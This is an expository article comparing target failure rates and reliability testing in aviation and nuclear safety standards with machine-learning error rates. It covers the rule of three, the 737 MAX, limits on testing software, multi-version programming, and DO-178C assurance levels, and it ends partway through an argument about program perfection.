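# Target failure rates in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices compared with the reliability of machine learning

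## What a target failure rate is and how it is tested

A target failure rate is a limit on how often a system may fail in a stated way. A regulator, standards body or designer sets it before the system goes into service. Aviation authorities, for example, ask that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Builders of machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, usually report the percentage of test cases the system gets wrong. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), researchers regard a 5 percent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards call for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) in critical subsystems.

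These numbers count different things. The aviation figure counts disasters per hour, and the ImageNet figure counts wrong labels per photograph. A car camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 of them an hour, and at a 5 percent error rate about 1,800 would carry a wrong label. Most of those would hurt nobody, because another picture follows a tenth of a second later and because calling a van a truck changes little. To get from the percentage to a failure rate, an engineer would need to know which mistakes lead to a crash and how often they come up on the road. A benchmark score contains neither. (The National Academies' own conversion is also off by a factor of ten: the 99.99999999 percent in the text corresponds to one failure in ten billion.)

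The mismatch comes partly from training and habit. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, complained that machine learning lacked a framework for reasoning about failures, which engineers of bridges and nuclear plants had long needed. Six years later the National Academies committee found that machine learning and safety engineering had different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other.

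### Failure, severity and the units of measurement

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, define a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds therefore fails if it takes 16 seconds but not if it takes 14, even if its designer was aiming for ten. Reliability engineers call a deviation from the design target that still meets the requirement an error, whereas in machine learning an error is any wrong output. An image classifier's error rate can therefore be measured by scoring its outputs, but it has no failure rate until someone specifies what it must do and how well.

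Severity is the amount of harm to people, property or the environment. The National Academies committee treats risk as a function of both severity and frequency, which makes it possible to compare a rare reactor meltdown with an everyday car crash. The committee defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. For example, society may tolerate more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

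The numerical targets in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, count only dangerous failures, such as a shutdown valve staying open in an emergency, which may kill people. They do not count a valve closing unnecessarily, which reduces a plant's production. ImageNet's error rate, by contrast, counts every wrong label equally.

Engineers state a target as either a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a year of reactor operation, and it suits equipment that runs continuously. For equipment that acts only when needed, engineers can use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is required to act. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives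 an example of each: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control, and 10⁻³ per demand for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

Those two figures are closer in strictness than the millionfold difference between them suggests, because the shutdown software matters only when something else has already gone wrong. If that happened once in ten years, a 10⁻³ chance of failure on demand would mean one unprotected emergency in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

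### Random and systematic failures

A random failure comes from wear or breakage. Nobody can predict the day corrosion will jam a particular valve, but records from many similar valves give a usable failure rate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an emergency shutdown function of the kind found in process plants. Its valve assembly has about 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Technicians test it once a year, so a hidden failure lasts about half a year (4,380 hours) on average before a test reveals it. Multiplying the failure rate by 4,380 hours gives a probability of failure on demand a little under 1 percent.

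The plant in the example has two such valves, either of which can stop the flow. If their failures were independent, both would fail on roughly one demand in 10,000. The Association calculates a probability about ten times higher, 1.05 × 10⁻³, because it assumes that 10 percent of valve failures have a common cause that disables both valves. Adding the sensors and electronics brings the failure probability of the whole function to 1.29 × 10⁻³. For the same equipment, the figure rises to 3.39 × 10⁻³ when the calculation allows for yearly tests that miss some faults and for more shared causes among the redundant parts. So even for hardware with good records, a stated probability can change by a factor of two or three depending on the analyst's assumptions.

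A systematic failure comes from a fault in the requirements or design and happens whenever the triggering circumstances occur. For example, a program that mishandles one combination of inputs will do so every time until somebody changes the code. A second copy of the program offers no protection, because both copies fail together. Ladkin (2018) points out in *Systematic and random error in systems* that IEC 61508 classes every failure other than hardware breakdown as systematic.

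The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still lets a manufacturer claim the numerical target for a safety function if the manufacturer has met all of the standard's requirements. Littlewood thinks the usual vocabulary is misleading and that it is meaningful to speak of a rate for these failures. He argues that the fault does not change, but the time when an input next triggers it is uncertain, so users see failures at unpredictable times.

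Littlewood agrees that a program's failure probability can't be calculated from a catalogue of parts, but he argues that it exists and can be estimated by watching the program run. The probability applies to the program under a particular operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the program meets in real use, and it may not hold in different surroundings. A trained neural network has no parts that wear out, so its mistakes are systematic, and any failure probability for it has to be estimated in this way.

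### How small probabilities accumulate

Suppose that each action carries a probability p of failure and that the actions are independent. The chance of getting through one action safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of failure per request, p, is one in a million and the number of requests, n, is one million, the probability of at least one failure, P, is about 63 percent. A service that handled a million requests a day would face that probability every day. To reduce it to 1 percent a day, p would have to be about one in a hundred million. When n × p is well below 1, P is close to n × p. The National Academies report puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took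 one flight a day for 50 years, or about 18,000 flights, would have a total fatality risk of about 0.2 percent.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. Systematic failures tend to cluster, because a situation that triggers a fault once often persists or returns. The expected number of failures is still n × p, but a run with no failures becomes more likely, and a run with at least one failure is likely to contain several.

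### The rule of three

Testers of a very reliable system usually face a record with no failures in it, and they need to know what that record proves. If the true failure probability is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

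Showing that the probability of failure is no worse than 10⁻³ therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000. Both are feasible for a shutdown system on a test bench. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same rule, with hours in place of trials, requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Higher confidence requires more testing. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives Littlewood's figures of about 4,600 failure-free demands for 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. At 95 percent confidence, one failure during the run raises the 3 to about 4.7. Littlewood also gives a Bayesian version, in which an observer who has seen a system run for some number of hours without failing can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will last as long again.

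The rule applies only if the trials are statistically valid, meaning that each situation occurs as often in testing as in operation, and the system stays unchanged. Three thousand easy cases provide little evidence about hard ones. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so Littlewood conservatively advises treating a corrected program as a new one and restarting the count from zero. The result limits what the tester may claim, but the system's actual failure rate may be far below 10⁻³. Some systems have shown very high reliability in service that no test beforehand could have established.

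### A common scale

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a band of target failure rates, which the 61508 Association gives per demand and a wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics gives per hour. The table lists these bands with the amount of failure-free testing that would show, at 95 percent confidence, that a system meets each band's upper limit. The testing amounts come from the rule of three.

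| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

According to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the per-demand bands apply to functions that face at most one demand a year, and the hourly bands apply to functions that face more. The columns match at that boundary because a system that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 produces dangerous events at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is close to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

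The scale of integrity levels stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC sets these lower limits for any single safety system because it considers them the best that relatively complex equipment can achieve at present, though simple designs may do better. The scale only partly covers artificial intelligence. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three technology classes. It applies to the first class as it stands and to the second together with a separate technical specification. For the third, the integrity levels apply only to the hardware that runs the software.

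### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a system needs a target failure rate depends on how much harm one mistake can do before anybody corrects it. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, use the same criterion to separate low-stakes from high-stakes situations. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then keep training the system on the cases that arise. It may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining catches up before the losses grow large. Christiano uses ρ for the maximum harm from one decision and k for the number of decisions made before new data can reach the system through training. The aim is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned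 system, to the order of ρ × k × √T. Since this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks with time. The guarantee is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In a high-stakes setting it is not small, because a single action can cause serious harm before anyone can step in, however good the average behaviour is. Christiano separates the two problems because he can define the low-stakes one precisely but does not yet know how to formulate the problem of handling catastrophes. He still considers low-stakes situations potentially dangerous, since many small decisions that nobody understands could add up to a very bad outcome.

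## Airliner systems and the one-in-a-billion target

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers guidance on meeting the main rule for aircraft systems, which requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft.

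The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for "extremely improbable" comes from the guidance, not the rule. The guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer may propose another way of showing that its design complies.

### Two derivations of the figure

The number dates from the certification of Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that roughly 10 percent of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

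At first this was a limit on all catastrophic failure conditions added together, and no individual condition had a number of its own. To apply it, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and sum the probabilities, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

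10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

None of the three inputs was measured on Concorde. The first was the accident rate at the time, so the target in effect required systems in new aircraft to be no more dangerous than those in existing ones. The FAA had a similar aim when it adopted the British values in 1982. Designers were adding more functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and the agency wanted to keep these functions from making catastrophic accidents more likely. The assumed number of conditions, 100, is probably the weakest input. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would reach 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the original allowance.

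*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives another derivation, taken from an earlier work. It starts from the official meaning of "extremely improbable", which describes a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose the type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Suppose also that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. If none of these 100 failures is to happen in 10 million hours, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

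The two routes give the same figure because both assume 100 failure conditions and allow them 10⁻⁷ per hour in total. The second route can also be used to check how well the figure matches the verbal definition. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures in the fleet's lifetime would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. The match is worse for larger fleets. A type with 5,000 aircraft, each flown for the same number of hours, would accumulate about 500 million hours. A single failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would then have about a 40 percent chance of occurring in the fleet, which is hard to call unexpected.

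### Severity and allowed probability

The catastrophic limit is the strictest on a scale where the allowed probability falls as the harm grows. The table lists the FAA's classes and defines each probability term.

| Severity | Typical effects | Allowed probability | Meaning of the term | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | | None |
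| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries | Remote | Not expected on each aircraft, but possible several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | Possible a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁷ |
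| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁹ |

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft or to a single part. An aircraft with 100 such conditions could have a total probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour and still comply. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and several combinations of broken parts may lead to it. Analysts add up the probabilities of those combinations, and the sum has to meet the target.

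The limits are approximate. The FAA asks for probabilities "on the order of" the stated values because data on part failures are seldom precise. For the two strictest classes, it accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit, and sometimes more after a case-by-case review. It is stricter about averaging. If a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer may not spread the risk over the hours of cruising beforehand and must treat the probability per flight as though the flight lasted one hour. Otherwise a landing failure on a ten-hour flight could be ten times as likely and still appear to meet the target.

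Engineers classify each failure condition by severity before they calculate anything. For each of the aircraft's functions, they judge how its loss or malfunction would affect the aircraft, its crew and everyone else. They may draw on tests, simulators and service experience, but the FAA regards the classification as necessarily qualitative. If engineers rate a condition hazardous instead of catastrophic, the allowed probability rises a hundredfold and the ban on single failures no longer applies. They also have to consider combinations, since failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together.

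### Hidden failures and shared causes

Because no single failure may be catastrophic, calculations for catastrophic conditions normally involve two or more failures. Consider a device with a backup, where losing both would destroy the aircraft. The backup may break without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. In the FAA's example, the hidden failure is present with probability 1/1000, and the other failure happens at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Multiplying them gives

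10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour

which just meets the target. If the main device were ten times less reliable, failing at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the backup could be broken only one time in 10,000.

The chance that the backup is broken depends partly on how often somebody checks it. The FAA estimates that chance by multiplying the backup's failure rate by the time between checks. A backup that fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore needs a check at least every 1,000 hours to stay within the 1/1000 limit. This method is stricter than the 61508 Association's valve calculation, which used half the interval.

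The FAA also limits each factor separately, so a manufacturer can't make up for a neglected backup with an excellent main device. In one of its examples, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with 1,000 hours between checks, and an active failure occurs at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The probability of having both on a flight of two and a half hours is 10⁻⁹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the target. The combination still fails to comply, because four aircraft in every thousand would be flying with a broken backup. Their crews wouldn't know that one more failure would be catastrophic.

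The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose 1 percent of the main device's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a leak that soaks both. The probability of losing both from that cause alone is 1 percent of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times the target. Better maintenance of the backup would not help, since the leak would disable a healthy backup too. With the 10 percent share that the 61508 Association assumed for its valves, the probability would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. If every failure of the main device also disabled the backup, it would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as with no backup.

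The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the combined failure would be catastrophic, the design is unacceptable, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

Manufacturers look for shared causes of failure in three kinds of study. The first covers equipment in the same part of the aircraft, where a fault in one unit might damage another. The second covers outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. The third covers mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several units at once. A shared power supply, or a sensor that feeds several systems, can also cause apparently redundant systems to fail together.

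### What the number leaves out

Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, whatever its calculated probability of failure, and make sure that the aircraft survives. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target is therefore not enough if the failure of one part could destroy the aircraft. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would rule them out, but a manufacturer cannot argue for that exception with a calculated probability, even one as low as 10⁻¹².

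The FAA intends the numbers only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which are in effect failures to which engineers can attach a rate. The calculation excludes design mistakes. For those, manufacturers of complex systems rely on development assurance, meaning evidence that they specified, built and checked the design rigorously. The calculation also excludes some physical hazards that separate rules cover, such as fragments that burst out of an engine and certain jams of the flight controls.

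Even within those limits, a calculation can rest on poor data. To work out how often a failed stall warning would matter, an analyst needs to know how often flights get into conditions that call for the warning. The FAA lists two acceptable values: 1 in 100 flights, from observation in service, and 4 in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The choice between them changes the result by a factor of 2,500, which could determine whether a manufacturer meets the target.

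The FAA treats a calculated 10⁻⁹ as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. If experience indicates that a supposedly extremely improbable failure can happen, the calculation does not make the design acceptable. The agency states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept the Concorde numbers because service experience with the whole method, including redundancy and engineering judgment, has been acceptable. Because that experience reflects the whole method, it is hard to say how much the numbers contributed.

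### The target beside the accident record

Accident statistics normally count accidents per flight. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal (IATA, 2026). In 2021–2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, as in the FAA's example, the five-year rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. That is about 70 times the 10⁻⁹ limit, but the limit applies to a single failure condition and the accident rate covers all causes. The totals that the British regulators started from are a better comparison. Fatal accidents from all causes are now rarer than the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the regulators allowed for systems alone, provided the average flight is longer than about 1.8 hours. The match isn't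 exact, because the British figure was for "severe" accidents and IATA counts any accident that kills someone.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining risk comes from failed equipment. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, concentrates on five types of accident that have historically killed the most people, including mid-air collisions and crews flying a working aircraft into the ground. The five types made up more than half of fatal accidents in 2025. These categories describe what happened to the aircraft rather than why, so a loss of control may or may not begin with a broken part.

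The yearly figures are also small enough to be unstable. According to IATA, fatal accidents rose from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025. ICAO, which counts only scheduled flights and recorded 85 accidents in 2025 to IATA's 51, reported a fall from ten fatal accidents to four. Both organisations recorded more deaths than the year before, largely because of the Air India crash, which accounted for 241 of the 394 deaths on board in IATA's count for 2025. A change in definition or a single crash can reverse the apparent trend, so the five-year averages are a better guide.

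No accident record could confirm that a particular failure condition meets its target. Assuming an average flight of two and a half hours, the world's airliners together fly about 97 million hours a year, so they would need about 30 years to fly the 3 billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires. Most aircraft types make up only a fraction of the world fleet and would need far longer. The record can show much sooner that a failure is far more common than its limit allows.

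### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, provided evidence of that kind. An automatic system called MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots could not recover, and 346 people died.

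MCAS acted on the reading of one sensor at a time. Under the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic, this design was acceptable only if a false reading counted as less than catastrophic. That judgment depended on the pilots, whom Boeing expected to recognise the unwanted movement and stop it with a procedure they already knew.

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers may still assume in their safety analyses that the crew will respond correctly to a failure, provided it is recognisable and the response does not overload them. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put a probability on crew error, so the analysis treats a correct response as certain. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that started the emergency also set off other cockpit warnings, which made it harder for the pilots, who were the safeguard, to work out what was wrong. In hardware, this would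 be called a common-cause failure.

A rough calculation helps to separate the fault's misjudged severity from its frequency. The type had been in service for less than two years, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying by the end. If 400 had each flown 3,000 hours a year for two full years, the total would have been 2.4 million hours, which is certainly an overestimate. Two fatal failures in that time is a rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 800 times the limit for a catastrophic condition, and the true rate was higher. Yet the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would have allowed 24 such failures in that time, and six even in a quarter of it. A sensor fault this frequent is tolerable if crews can reliably deal with it. The mistake was expecting that they would, and a more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected it.

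After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. As the law required, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. Where a safety case relies on the crew, manufacturers should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. If the crew can't be expected to do what is necessary in time, the FAA wants the manufacturer to change the task or the system.

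## Flight software and the limits of testing

The FAA's failure calculations leave out design mistakes, the only kind of fault software has. One way to fill the gap would be to run the finished software long enough to measure its failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long that would take.

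### Testing until something fails

Butler and Finelli start from a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before failing. Waiting for that failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

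Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, too few to estimate a rate well. By the rule of three, they would need about three times as many hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement.

### Repairing bugs and extrapolating

In practice, testers repair a program each time it fails, which usually makes it more reliable. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli checked whether using such a model would shorten testing.

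They first converted the requirement into a failure probability per input. A flight control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so it may fail on at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs

They then took data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of the six programs, A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive versions. The results lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair reducing the failure probability by a factor of about four. If the line continued, A1 would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed.

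Finding these bugs would take too long. A bug that affects a fraction p of inputs appears, on average, after 1/p inputs. The 23rd and last bug would affect about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs, so finding it alone would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

For A1, extrapolation shortens the test by a factor of only about three. The last bug that must be fixed appears almost as rarely as the failures that the requirement permits, so finding it takes almost as long as testing the finished program. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it extends the line more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the data and assumes that every repair works.

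Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 seconds after 130. Between those points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent bugs tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer bugs, which take longer to find and improve reliability less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

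### An exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli found that measurement is feasible when a system receives few inputs per flight and testers can supply them faster than they would arrive in service. The expected test time is the time needed to test one input, multiplied by the number of inputs per flight and divided by the permitted failure probability. The table shows the expected time to the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement stays at 10⁻⁹ over ten hours.

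| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This doesn't help with flight control, because its programs need ten or more inputs a second to control the aircraft. Butler and Finelli also consider the figures for slow systems optimistic, because a system that decides once a day usually takes longer than a tenth of a second to decide, and someone or something has to check each answer.

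### What a clean record proves

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same problem from the side of the evidence, using the Bayesian model that gives a program with a clean record a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ clean hours, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the probability of surviving another million is only about 0.1 percent.

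An observer who already trusts the program can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. To reach 50 percent after a clean test, the observer must have put the probability at about 46 percent beforehand, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

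The developer's track record is one possible source of prior trust. If a development method has produced n programs and all of them have met their reliability requirement, the same style of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Eight successes out of eight justify 90 percent confidence, while 99.9 percent confidence would take 998 successes out of 998. Each earlier program counts as a success only if it was ultra-reliable in service, and few developers have records that could show this.

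Computing has become cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies of a program could get through 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that much longer tests are now feasible, but argue that doubts about the test itself then matter more. The simulator may not reproduce real operation, and the program that checks the outputs may be wrong. A situation that comes up once in a billion flight hours could on its own violate Butler and Finelli's requirement, and a simulator whose designers never thought of it would not produce it, however long it ran.

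Rushby considers it feasible to measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit of this kind, because the failure rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

### Several versions of the same program

Engineers who cannot measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ directly might be able to calculate it from larger ones, as they do for hardware with backups. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each run once a second and fail on one execution in a million. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least two versions failing on the same execution would be about 3 × 10⁻¹². The system would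 then fail about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, although testers would only have measured probabilities of 10⁻⁶.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

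Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The result can't be explained by programmers having shared a classroom, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

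Four of the programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 cases where the second did.

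Two programs can also fail together when their mistakes are different, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each program fails on one input in 1,000, and that all of these failures fall within the hardest 1 percent of inputs. Each program then fails on a tenth of the hard inputs. Even if the failures are independent within that group, both programs fail on 1 percent of hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give one in a million.

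Knight and Leveson's programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and solved a single problem. Their result showed that multi-version programming may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, but not, as they noted, that the method is useless. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus aircraft had flown for a very large number of hours with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where the diversity applied. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply.

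Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the level aircraft need. Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two versions fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, so the testers might assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times too low. An experiment can show that versions of modest reliability fail together too often, as Knight and Leveson's did. To show that very reliable versions don't fail together too often, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

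### Assurance levels instead of measurement

Regulators therefore rely mainly on development assurance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the industry standard DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software complies with the rules. The standard sets objectives for planning, development and checking, and describes the evidence that shows a developer has met them.

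The number of objectives depends on how much harm a software failure could do. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* lists 71 objectives for Level A. For 30 of them, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

Rushby questions the connection between these levels and the FAA's probabilities. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Level C had 57 objectives, Level B had 65 and Level A had 66. These levels correspond to the FAA's limits of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody has shown why the eight extra objectives at Level B should make software a hundred times more reliable than at Level C, or why one more at Level A should produce the same improvement over Level B.

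The step from Level B to Level A is the hardest to justify. For Level B, the tests must make each decision in the program come out both true and false. For Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Such testing can reveal mistakes in the logic, but it does not provide an estimate of a failure rate, because the test cases do not occur with the same frequencies as in flight.

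The 1985 edition of DO-178 set no numerical requirement for software errors, stating that the available methods for estimating their probability did not inspire enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as requiring a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. They later acknowledged that some people had called this summary a caricature. But they argued that if the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from an analysis of how much risk an aircraft may pose, it should cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes.

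### Possible perfection

Rushby develops Littlewood's suggestion for connecting assurance with probability. Developers use careful specification, checking and proof to try to remove every fault, so this work is better evidence that a program never fails than that it fails at some particular low rate. Rushby calls a program perfect if it will never fail however long it runs. Perfection is stronger than correctness, because a program can match its written requirements and still fail if those requirements are wrong.

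An assessor cannot be certain that a program is perfect but can give a probability. Whatever the program does on a randomly chosen demand, it is either perfect or imperfect, so

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first product is zero, because a perfect program does not fail. In the second, the probability of failure if imperfect is at most 1. Therefore

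P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

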